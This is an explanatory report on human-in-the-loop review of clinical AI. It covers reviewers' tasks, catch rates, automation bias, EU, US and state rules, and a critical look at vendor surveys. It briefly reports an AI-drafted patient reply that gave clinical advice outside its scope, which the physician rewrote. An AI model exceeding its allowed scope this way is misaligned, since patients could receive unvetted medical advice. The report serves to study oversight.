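# Human review of clinical AI: what effectiveness ratings show and what they leave unmeasured

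## What does a human in the loop do in clinical AI?

In medicine, a human in the loop is a qualified person who reviews what an AI system produces before it affects a patient's care. The output may be a mark on an X-ray, a risk score, a draft letter or a suggested diagnosis, and the reviewer is usually the clinician who would otherwise have done the work alone. Many laws, guidelines and hospital policies allow AI in patient care only with this review, a condition called a human-in-the-loop requirement. The rationale is that software makes mistakes and a clinician who knows the patient will catch them. Finding out how many mistakes clinicians do catch requires a fairly exact picture of what reviewers do.

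In 2023 physicians at UC San Diego Health began to receive AI-drafted replies to their patients' messages. One draft answered a patient whose knee had stopped hurting but whose elbow was painful. It began with a friendly sentence about the knee, then mentioned a possible X-ray or a referral for physical therapy. The physician kept the friendly sentence and rewrote the rest to say that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a fall or a blow to the elbow, and that the patient should come in for an examination first. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) print both texts in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* and point out that the draft included clinical advice, which was outside its scope.

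The physician's screen offered two buttons, "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply". By default, the software added a line telling the patient that a machine had written part of the message and that the named physician had reviewed and edited it. Because the software added this line automatically, it doesn't show how closely anyone read the draft.

### The reviewer's task in four kinds of system

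AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician's role as shifting from decision-maker to AI reviewer. The clinician accepts, rejects or revises what the software offers instead of writing the message or making the diagnosis from scratch, often with little insight into how the software arrived at its output. The difficulty of this review depends on what else the clinician can look at and how much time they have.

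**Image reading.** A radiologist checking a mammogram with AI sees the ordinary images with marks over suspicious areas, and often a score for the whole exam. The radiologist has unusually good independent evidence for checking the AI's output, because the images are on the screen and earlier ones may be available for comparison. However, time is short, as reading a screening exam commonly takes about 30 to 90 seconds.

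Clinicians can find it hard to disagree with an AI tool even when they have the evidence at hand. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, while the AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the lack of a biopsy, work that accepting it would avoid. If the doctor overrides the flag and the software turns out to be right, the patient comes to harm.

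Software that produces risk scores and alerts uses the patient's record to calculate how likely an event is, such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinician sees a number or a warning. They can examine the patient and read the chart, but the software used largely the same information, so the chart offers less of a second opinion than it seems to. The predicted event has not happened yet, and there is no image in which to look for it. The time available for review depends on the ward. The warning interrupts other work, and suspected sepsis does not allow long deliberation.

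Prescribing alerts are similar but easier to check. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated system in which an alert appeared after the user entered a prescription. The user could remove the drug or override the alert and give a reason. They could also check the alert against independent evidence by clicking a link on the same screen to a standard drug reference.

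**Drafted messages and visit notes.** A clinician reviewing a drafted message sees the patient's question and a proposed answer. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, describe one such system at a Dutch university hospital. A language model (software that generates text) sorted each incoming message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. A second model then wrote the draft from a fixed set of instructions for that category, the patient's message and selected chart items, such as age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. The clinicians could not see the instructions, but they could open the full chart, and many would remember the patient, so they could know a good deal that the model did not.

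Clinicians have little time to use that knowledge. In San Diego, physicians with access to drafts spent a median of about half a minute reading before they began a reply, and then 60 to 71 seconds on the reply itself. At the Dutch hospital, the whole process took a median of about two and a half minutes when the clinician kept a fair part of the draft. Any look at the chart has to fit into that time. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* mentions several faults to look for: drafts that run too long, skip a follow-up question, or include irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. A skipped question is probably the hardest of these to spot, because there is no wrong sentence to notice.

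An ambient scribe is software that listens to the consultation and writes the visit note, which the clinician then reads and signs. Unless the system keeps a recording or transcript, the clinician has to check the note mainly against their own memory, which fades over a day of appointments. AHRQ also cites the generation effect, a finding from psychology that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they merely read it. A clinician who no longer writes the notes may therefore remember the consultation less well when checking them. Published timings for reviewing notes are harder to find than for reviewing messages.

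When a language model gives diagnostic advice, the clinician sees text, typically one or more possible diagnoses, sometimes while the patient is still there. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 experiment, physicians interviewed a simulated patient by voice while an AI system offered suggestions. The simulated patient answered only what the physician asked. A doctor who doubted a suggestion could test it with another question or a simple examination, which isn't possible with a finished X-ray. This checking has to fit within the visit, so it leaves less time for questions about the doctor's own ideas.

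Fluent, assured language may also make the advice harder to judge by conveying more confidence than the content deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises this concern and calls it plausible, but found no studies that had tested it directly.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

All the arrangements so far put a person between the software and the patient. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), the US professional society for people who work on health information systems, distinguishes this arrangement from two looser ones in its one-page chart, *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*. With a human in the loop, a person approves the output before anything happens. With a human on the loop, the AI acts on its own while a person supervises and steps in if needed. With the human out of the loop, the AI decides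 and acts without human review.

The Dutch message system is a clear case of human-in-the-loop oversight, because the software prevented clinicians from sending a draft straight to the patient. If the same system sent routine replies on its own, and a nurse watched a dashboard and handled the ones it flagged, that would be human-on-the-loop oversight. If nobody watched the dashboard, the human would be out of the loop, regardless of the written policy.

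Real systems can mix these. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* describes a proposal in which the AI estimates both the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty. The AI's decision stands when the uncertainty is low, and radiologists read the exam as usual when it is high, so a human is in the loop for only some patients.

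Fields use "human in the loop" differently, which causes a fair amount of confusion. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this to differences in method and a lack of standard terms. Their review uses the phrase for almost any human input that affects how a model is developed, deployed, supervised or governed, such as labelling training images. They also cite a scheme with five positions, including a human "over" the loop, who sets the system's goals and limits, and a human "under" it, whose behaviour the system steers. In health policy, the phrase nearly always means a clinician who checks outputs.

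### AMIA's wider loops

AMIA considers the narrower sense of "human in the loop" too narrow. Its 2026 document on AI in clinical decision support, *Proposed Policy Positions*, calls the concept "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and divides it into several loops, each with different people and decisions.

In the design loop, clinicians and patients help build and refine the tool. The Dutch hospital tested each version of the instructions on at least 20 old patient messages per category, and clinicians commented on whether the resulting drafts were correct, harmful or useful. Six physicians then tried the tool for three months in a dummy version of the record system.

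Most people mean the clinical loop when they talk about a human in the loop. It covers who prompts the system, who receives and interprets the output, how the output appears on the screen, and whether the clinician accepts, modifies or overrides it. The elbow message is an example from this loop.

In the governance loop, people decide which tools an organisation deploys and where, who approves them, what evidence the tools need and which trade-offs are acceptable. AMIA adds a learning loop that comes afterwards, in which people monitor the model's performance, look for drift (a gradual change in how well it works), audit its accuracy and fairness, and take responsibility when it changes.

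AMIA argues for the extra loops because a clinician has limited information in any one interaction. Someone who audits a thousand drafts can tell that the system has been getting worse since its last update, which a physician reading a single draft cannot. Even within the clinical loop, a person can be present without being able to review the output. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a paper by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen that names four conditions for effective human judgment: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene.

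The AMIA paper also observes that people generally regard decision support as lower risk when a clinician stands between it and the patient, and it recommends the strictest regulation for systems that act alone. That is sensible if the clinician catches errors, but if the clinician catches few, the lower risk rating is based on a safeguard that does little.

### Four outcomes and two rates

One can count how often a reviewer catches errors. The AI's output is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or changes it, which gives four outcomes.

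| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | The patient gets a right output | Harmful override, if the change makes it wrong |
| **AI output is wrong** | Missed error | Caught error, if the change puts it right |

The catch rate, calculated from the bottom row, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. The harmful override rate, calculated from the top row, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

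In an invented example, an AI system drafts 1,000 replies, 50 of which contain an error. Physicians correct 30 of the 50, a catch rate of 60%. They also introduce errors into 19 of the 950 correct drafts, a harmful override rate of 2%. Because there are so many more correct drafts than faulty ones, this low rate adds almost as many errors as the 20 the physicians missed. The residual error rate, the share of all outputs still wrong after review, is therefore 39 in 1,000, or 3.9%.

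The two "ifs" in the table are needed because an edit doesn't always correct an error. A physician may rewrite a sound draft because it is stiff or too long, or rework a faulty one and leave the fault in. The number of edits therefore doesn't show how many errors physicians caught. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues measured how many words the draft and the sent message had in common, which shows how much the clinicians changed but not whether the draft was wrong. To find that out, someone has to establish the right answer separately.

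The reviewer cannot do this at the time. The endocrinologist with the thyroid nodule chooses the column, accept or change, without knowing the row. Clinicians still form opinions about how well review works, and surveys collect these opinions as effectiveness ratings. A hospital can collect hundreds of these ratings without counting any errors.

### Terms for what goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than the other evidence warrants. The endocrinologist would show it by ordering a biopsy solely because the AI flagged a nodule, even though the nodule looks plainly benign.

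Automation complacency is reduced checking of a machine that is usually right. For example, a physician who has seen two hundred sound drafts in a row might stop opening the medication list before sending the next one. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) notes that researchers had typically treated the two separately and attempts a single explanation for both. Roughly, bias concerns how much weight people give the advice, and complacency concerns whether they check it. Long-term reliance may also cause deskilling, the loss of a clinician's unaided ability. AHRQ's example is a radiologist who gradually becomes less proficient at reading scans without the software.

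One of the two kinds of mistake that result is the commission error, which means acting on wrong machine advice, as when a doctor withholds a safe drug because of a false alert. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines it more narrowly, as following wrong advice despite having clinical information that contradicts it. The broader definition is more useful for measuring review because it also counts reviewers who let an error through without looking for the contradicting information.

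An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact dangerously and no alert appears. These errors are a problem for any human-in-the-loop requirement, because the clinician is supposed to review the output and in these cases there is none.

To count such errors and calculate a catch rate, researchers need to know in advance where the AI output is wrong. A seeded error is a mistake that someone puts in the output on purpose, such as a wrong dose inserted into a draft reply to see whether the physician corrects it. Lyell and colleagues seeded both forms. Each of their prescribing scenarios contained one drug that the patient should not have, and the faulty version of the software showed no alert for that drug and a false alert for a safe one. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses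 to Patient Portal* summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians worked through 18 patient messages with AI drafts, and four of the drafts contained seeded errors.

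## Which rules require human review, and what do they check?

None of the main rules on clinical AI sets a catch rate that reviewers must reach, or requires a hospital to measure one with a seeded-error test like the one with the 18 patient messages. Most of the rules cover things an inspector can check on paper, such as whether the hospital has assigned a qualified reviewer and whether the software lets that person overrule it.

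### What the EU AI Act requires of the maker

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its most detailed duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. It divides these duties between providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, such as hospitals, which use it.

Human oversight starts with the provider. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A provider may build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the hospital to put in place, or do both. The measures have to match the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

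- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

A hospital can give its staff all five of these abilities without having anyone review every output. Article 14 therefore does not require a human in the loop in the strict sense. Human-on-the-loop oversight could satisfy it if the arrangement suited the risk.

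Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The article has no equivalent rule for a cancer diagnosis or a drug dose.

The statute names automation bias, but it only requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output. A radiologist can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong mark on a mammogram, so awareness alone is weak evidence of how many errors reviewers catch.

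Legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine this clause in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They find that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether the manual contains a warning about over-reliance, but can hardly establish whether a radiologist had that risk in mind during a particular exam.

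### What it requires of the hospital

*Article 26*, on the same European Commission site, requires the hospital to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements are close to the conditions for effective human judgment in the paper that Duke Health summarised, except that Article 26 does not mention time. "Support" could be read to include time, but the article leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources. It sets no limit on how many outputs one person may oversee and no minimum length for a review.

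The Act also does not define how much a competent overseer has to know. Article 4 separately covers AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use these systems sensibly. A 2026 amendment softened this article, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Article 26 also requires hospitals to monitor the system in use. They must keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the authorities and the provider or distributor. They must also report serious incidents immediately.

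None of these records would show what share of the system's errors reviewers catch. Logs can show how often a doctor overrode the system, but not how often the system was wrong. Incident reports cover serious incidents, which the Act defines to include deaths and serious harm to health. Errors that reviewers catch will rarely lead to either, and most errors they miss won't either, so a hospital with no serious incidents may have excellent reviewers, a very accurate system or good luck.

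In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) turn the hospital's duties into a ten-step plan and apply it to a fictional breast cancer system. The plan includes technical validation at each site and structured oversight to reduce automation bias. They put the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. They also cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act. They assumed a deadline of August 2026, which legislators have since moved.

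### How the Act applies to medical devices, and from when

When an AI system for patient care counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, it is usually because the system is a medical device. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Most diagnostic software in the EU needs this assessment. Dennstädt and colleagues note that whether a program is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A tool that drafts replies to patients may therefore not count as high-risk if its maker offers it only as a writing aid. In that case Article 14, which requires human oversight, doesn't apply, even though a mistake in a draft can harm a patient.

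In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and Council (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. For AI in medical devices and other regulated products, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, they apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

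Many systems will remain exempt for a while after those dates. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the date, it can keep selling that model, and hospitals can keep using it, without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private clinic could therefore use an unchanged 2027 diagnostic tool well into the 2030s without Article 14 ever applying to it.

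The Omnibus also settled, for now, a dispute over whether the AI Act should apply directly to medical devices. The EU already regulates them under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which covers laboratory and other tests on samples from the body. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements entirely into laws like these, while the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted both sets of rules to apply in parallel. The Council prevailed, and the final text removes only machinery from the group of products to which the Act applies in full, so medical devices stay in that group.

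The organisation that certifies the device, called a notified body, will check compliance with Article 14 in the same assessment. It assesses the product before sale, so it can examine the override function and the instructions, but not how a particular hospital's reviewers later behave. After sale, the Act relies on monitoring by providers and deployers. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The template could include a catch rate, but the Omnibus doesn't require one.

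Two further changes could weaken or move the oversight rules for devices. The first is in the Omnibus, which instructs the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that particular requirements of the AI Act can be limited. Those requirements include Article 14 but not Article 26. A device maker might therefore follow oversight rules from device law while the hospital still had to assign competent overseers under the AI Act.

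The other change would come from a revision of the MDR and IVDR that the Commission proposed in December 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that an adviser at the certification company TÜV SÜD said the AI requirements would in effect move into an annex of the device laws.

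On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the revision by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to the Romanian news site Calea Europeană (*PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*). The committee wants to remove requirements that duplicate each other in the AI Act and the MDR, and wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote in its 14–17 December session, and negotiations with the Council would follow, so the wording could still change a good deal.

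### The American test: could the clinician check the advice?

The main federal rule in the United States is an exemption. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a device such as a heart monitor.
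- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

The last condition makes human review part of the definition. The prescribing alerts that Lyell and colleagues simulated are a nearly ideal example, because the user could check each one against a drug reference. Mammography AI cannot qualify, because it analyses images.

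The FDA explains how it applies the conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, finalized in 2022 and revised in January 2026. For the review condition, it recommends that makers describe in plain language what the software is for, which patients and users it suits and what inputs it needs. It also recommends that they explain how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how it performed in validation studies. The FDA treats software for time-critical decisions as failing this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Many sepsis warnings would be devices for this reason. In the 2022 version, the FDA also cited automation bias, which it expected to be worse when people have to act urgently.

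Under the FDA's earlier guidance, software generally had to offer the clinician a set of options, and a program that named one specific treatment counted as a device. The 2026 revision says the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This removes a reason for makers to add clinically inappropriate options to a list, but it also means that some clinicians will see one answer with no alternative to compare it with.

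A maker can decide that its product meets the four conditions and sell it without submitting anything to the FDA. The conditions concern what the software makes possible and what the maker intends, so a program stays exempt even if none of the doctors who use it ever open the explanation.

Software that fails the test faces stricter requirements, and American law sometimes requires evidence of how the person and the software perform together. The FDA's regulation for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images requires makers to show that the software improves readers' performance. They typically do this by having a group of radiologists read the same cases with and without the software.

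Such a study comes closer to measuring review than anything in Articles 14 and 26 of the EU Act, but it doesn't necessarily yield a catch rate. Suppose the radiologists find eight more cancers with the software but wrongly dismiss two that it failed to mark. The overall result is an improvement, and the two missed cancers don't show up in it unless the maker reports separately on the cases the software got wrong. The study also takes place before the software is sold, with readers who know researchers are watching them.

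### Four state laws

Several states have written human review into their laws on insurers and the practice of medicine. The four below use it for quite different purposes.

**California SB 1120** applies to health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether care is medically necessary. Since 1 January 2025, such software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may do so, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. The law therefore requires a human in the loop for refusals. An insurer could still let software approve requests on its own, though a wrong approval usually harms the patient less than a wrong refusal.

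SB 1120 requires more evidence than the other three. Insurers must let the state inspect their tools and must periodically review the tools' performance, use and outcomes to make them as accurate and reliable as possible. An insurer could meet that review duty by comparing the software's recommendations with physicians' final decisions. But agreement with a wrong recommendation would then count as a success, and the law doesn't require anyone to establish the right answer independently.

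**California AB 3030** took effect on the same day and covers messages that generative AI writes to patients about their clinical information. Clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices must add a notice that AI generated the message, with instructions for reaching a person. No notice is required if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. The law does not define "read and reviewed", set a minimum review time or specify what to check.

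Under AB 3030, the San Diego physicians could send reviewed drafts without the notice that their software added by default. The patient loses little if the physician reviews the draft carefully, but if the physician only skims it, the patient receives a barely checked message with no warning. Neither the patient nor the state can easily tell how careful the review was.

**Texas SB 1188**, in force since 1 September 2025, lets health practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, if they act within their licence and review all records they create with it. The Texas Medical Board's rules on medical records set the standard for this review. The law does not require practitioners to count the mistakes they find. They must also tell patients that they use AI for these purposes, even if they review its output. Patients in Texas may therefore be told about AI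 use when patients in California would not be, even if their doctors checked the output equally well.

Under **the Illinois law on AI in therapy**, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025, a licensed therapist may use AI to draft a treatment plan or therapeutic recommendations but must review and approve them. The therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions or mental states, even with human approval. The client must consent in writing before AI helps with a session that the therapist records or transcribes. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

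Illinois bans some uses outright, so it does not rely on therapists to catch errors in live conversations. It still relies on them for treatment plans, which they must approve, but it does not require evidence that their approval improves the plans.

### The World Health Organization's guidance

The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot bind hospitals, but governments draw on its advice. Its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, sets out six principles. The autonomy principle is that people should remain in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions. The guidance also introduces "human warranty", in which clinicians and patients evaluate a technology during its development and use, with human supervision at set points. This is broader than a clinician checking one output, and closer to the governance and learning loops that AMIA describes.

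In 2024 the WHO added guidance on large multi-modal models, which can take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. The WHO names automation bias as a risk and recommends that independent third parties audit these systems after release if they are used on a large scale. An audit could measure a catch rate, although the WHO doesn't prescribe one.

In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) count the WHO's work among the approaches that establish principles on human autonomy, safety, transparency and accountability. They argue that meaningful oversight takes competence and independent judgment, not just a person's formal presence in the process. Most of the rules above do require a qualified person, but independent judgment is much harder to write into a statute. The FDA exemption comes closest to requiring it, since the clinician must at least be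 able to see the reasons for the advice.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who reviews | What counts as review | Evidence demanded | Catch rate required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (devices: from August 2028) | People assigned to oversight | Being able to understand, override and stop the system | Assessment of the design before sale | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (devices: from August 2028) | Competent, trained staff with authority and support | Oversight as the provider's instructions specify | Logs, monitoring, incident reports | No |
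| US decision-support exemption | Health professional | Being able to review the basis of the advice | None submitted to the FDA | No |
| US rule for software that marks medical images | Trained image reader | Reading the images with the software | Tests showing that readers improve | No, but the tests measure reader and software together |
| California SB 1120 | Licensed physician or other competent professional | Deciding after considering the patient's history and circumstances | Inspection, periodic review of the tool's performance | No |
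| California AB 3030 | Licensed or certified health professional | Reading and reviewing the message | None specified | No |
| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioner using the AI | Reviewing all AI-created records to the medical board's standards | None specific to AI errors | No |
| Illinois therapy law | Licensed therapist | Reviewing and approving plans and recommendations | Written consent for recorded sessions | No |
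| WHO guidance (not binding) | Clinicians, patients, outside auditors | Supervision at set points during development and use | Recommended audits after release | No |

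## What have surveys found when they ask how well human review works?

The survey result that comes closest to an effectiveness rating for human review is from Carta Healthcare, a US company that sells AI-assisted data services to hospitals. In August 2026 it published *81% of Health System IT Leaders Say Clinicians Must Stay in Control*, which reports a survey of members of the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives (CHIME), the professional association for hospitals' chief information officers and other senior technology executives. Of those surveyed, 77% said they had seen better outcomes when AI was used alongside clinicians than when it was used on its own, and none said that the collaboration had failed to help.

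An executive can make that comparison only after seeing AI work alone, ideally on the same task, and few hospitals are likely to have used the same tool both with and without human review. Carta's release also doesn't define "outcomes". *Carta Healthcare Survey* (Pennic, 2026) refers to clinical and operational outcomes, which could include anything from fewer missed cancers to faster paperwork.

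Technology executives also see most clinical outcomes second-hand, through whatever their organisation measures. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* describes a study of 25 health system executives by the research firm KLAS and the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh. The executives had no strong consensus on how to measure AI's success, and only 11 said they had a place to test other companies' AI tools. Some of the CHIME members who reported better outcomes may have relied on figures, but others probably had only an impression.

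Review can also be "better than AI alone" and still miss most errors. In the invented example of 1,000 drafts with 50 errors, physicians who corrected five errors and spoiled no correct drafts would improve on the AI alone while catching only 10% of the errors.

The headline figure of 81% is the share of respondents who rated clinician involvement in the design and deployment of AI as mostly or vitally important. In AMIA's terms, that mainly concerns the design and governance loops. An executive could want doctors to help choose and build the software and still be happy for it to send routine messages without anyone reading them first.

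### Four kinds of question

Questions about human review ask for quite different things, and it helps to sort them into four kinds:

- Importance: how much does review matter?
- Preference: which arrangement would people choose, for example a doctor's approval or a notice that AI wrote the text?
- Perceived effectiveness: how well do people think review works?
- Reported outcome: what do people say they have seen happen?

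Survey answers are effectiveness ratings only if they are about perceived effectiveness or reported outcomes. A respondent can consider human review extremely important and know that colleagues often skip it, just as a surgeon can with hand-washing. In the CHIME survey, the 81% figure is an importance rating and the 77% figure is a reported outcome.

### Carta's other surveys

Carta Healthcare had published a similar survey eight months earlier, *Healthcare Leaders Reject Autonomous AI, Favor Hybrid Intelligence for Accuracy and Trust* (2025). The market research firm Reaction Data ran it online in November 2025 among health system leaders who opted in on the basis of their role and expertise. Of the respondents, 75% called clinician involvement in design and deployment "critically important". In a separate question, 75% said they relied on human validation to make sure AI output was trustworthy.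 Half said AI should augment human decisions, 62.5% named misinterpretation of data as the top risk of unsupervised AI, and 12.5% said autonomous AI had delivered the most value in their organisation.

All of these percentages are multiples of 12.5, which is fairly strong evidence that the survey had eight respondents. The 62.5% would then be five people and the 12.5% one person. A larger sample could produce the same pattern by coincidence. With 16 respondents, about half of all possible results are multiples of 12.5%, so the chance that all five figures would be is roughly 1 in 32. With 80 respondents, it is about 1 in 100,000. Both estimates treat the five answers as independent, which they aren't quite. Carta's release does not give the number of respondents, and neither does *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* (Becker's Hospital Review) or *The Rise of Hybrid Intelligence*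 (Pennic, 2025).

By the same arithmetic, the sample in a later release, Carta Healthcare's *92% of Healthcare Leaders Won't Trust AI at Scale* (2026), could be as small as 27 people. Asked who owned AI strategy, 41% of respondents named clinical leadership, 19% the executive team and 15% IT, while 26% said there was no clear owner. After rounding, these percentages match 11, 5, 4 and 7 people out of 27. The percentages for what slows adoption (44%, 37%, 33% and 26%) also fit 27 people, and no smaller sample fits both sets. A larger sample could fit too, but Carta again doesn't report the sample size.

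Between these two surveys, a 31 March release from Carta Healthcare (2026) reported that 97% of healthcare professionals thought AI should support clinical expertise, not replace it, and that 67% said human review or validation was the main factor that increased their trust in AI output. This release also omits the sample size. Shryock (2026) nevertheless called it a "sweeping national survey" in *The one thing standing between AI and a health care disaster*, and Carta's chief executive, Dover (2026), cited the 97% in *Clinical Data Fidelity* as evidence of "near-total agreement" in the industry.

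Carta has a commercial interest in these results because its main product, which it calls Hybrid Intelligence, combines AI with clinically trained staff who extract and check data from patient records. Dover said the July survey "makes the case for Hybrid Intelligence better than we ever could." The results may still be right, and few people in healthcare would be surprised that executives like clinical oversight. But the company chose the subject and which results to put in the release, and readers can't check either choice without the full questionnaire and the number of respondents.

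### Polls of clinicians

Sermo, which runs an online network for physicians and sells survey research, discloses more about its sample. *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up* reports the company's poll of 116 US clinicians, which collected all its responses within five hours on 30 July 2026. Asked which one safeguard was most important to have in place before AI advice affects a patient's treatment, 53% chose mandatory physician review, 20% regulatory oversight and 18% disclosure of AI use. In a separate question, 99% agreed that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations.

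The safeguard question used the word "important" but made respondents choose between options, so it measures preference. A respondent might pick physician review because they think it catches many errors, or because the other safeguards seem even weaker.

The respondents included nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although Sermo calls them physicians. They were people on Sermo's platform who happened to answer that day, not a random sample. Even a random sample of 116 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way on the 53%. Physician review led regulatory oversight by enough that it would probably still come first in a better sample, but it is less certain that a majority would choose it.

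Wolters Kluwer, which publishes the clinical reference UpToDate, surveyed clinicians and patients. *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that roughly 90% of each group called it very or somewhat important for a human "expert-in-the-loop" to validate the sources and AI systems behind clinical content. This expert could be the doctor who reads the answer, or someone who approved the reference articles the AI system draws on months before any patient was involved. Wolters Kluwer employs experts for the latter kind of work, so the result suits its business. Another page of the same report, *Defining AI's role in the care setting remains a key challenge*, lists trust in a tool's source among the factors that clinicians most often prioritise when choosing one.

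One question in the Wolters Kluwer survey does address perceived effectiveness. It asked clinicians how confident they were that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting an outside source, and 73% were somewhat or very confident. Researchers could check these self-ratings by testing clinicians on answers with deliberately inserted errors. The 73% figure combines two levels of confidence and does not show how many wrong answers the clinicians would recognise.

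Confidence of this kind is less reliable if people don't know what errors to expect. *The Verification Gap*, a survey of 373 medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan, found that 40.2% of respondents, and 50.8% of the physicians among them, regularly used AI but had never heard that it can invent scientific references. These people couldn't have judged how well they catch fabricated references because they didn't know to look for them.

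Most clinicians in the Wolters Kluwer survey (77%) said they verify AI output, usually in databases such as UpToDate and PubMed or by clicking on the citations. But only 27% knew of published AI policies at their workplace, and 35% of those knew of guidelines for validating the accuracy of AI output, or about 9% of all the clinicians. The rest may well check carefully, but they decide for themselves how to do it.

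The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional association of US physicians, surveyed a much larger and better documented sample. The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption* reports that 1,692 physicians took part voluntarily in January and February 2026. AMA's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* (2026) notes that the results are self-reported and include some partly completed questionnaires. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports that 46% would never or rarely want patients to use AI to interpret their radiology results, and 49% said the same of pathology results. Both figures measure the preferences of physicians, whose profession does the reviewing.

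The health technology company Philips reports a still higher figure in its *Future Health Index*, where 93% of US healthcare professionals "insist on keeping a human in the loop". This figure also measures a preference.

### The Kenyan newborn-care study

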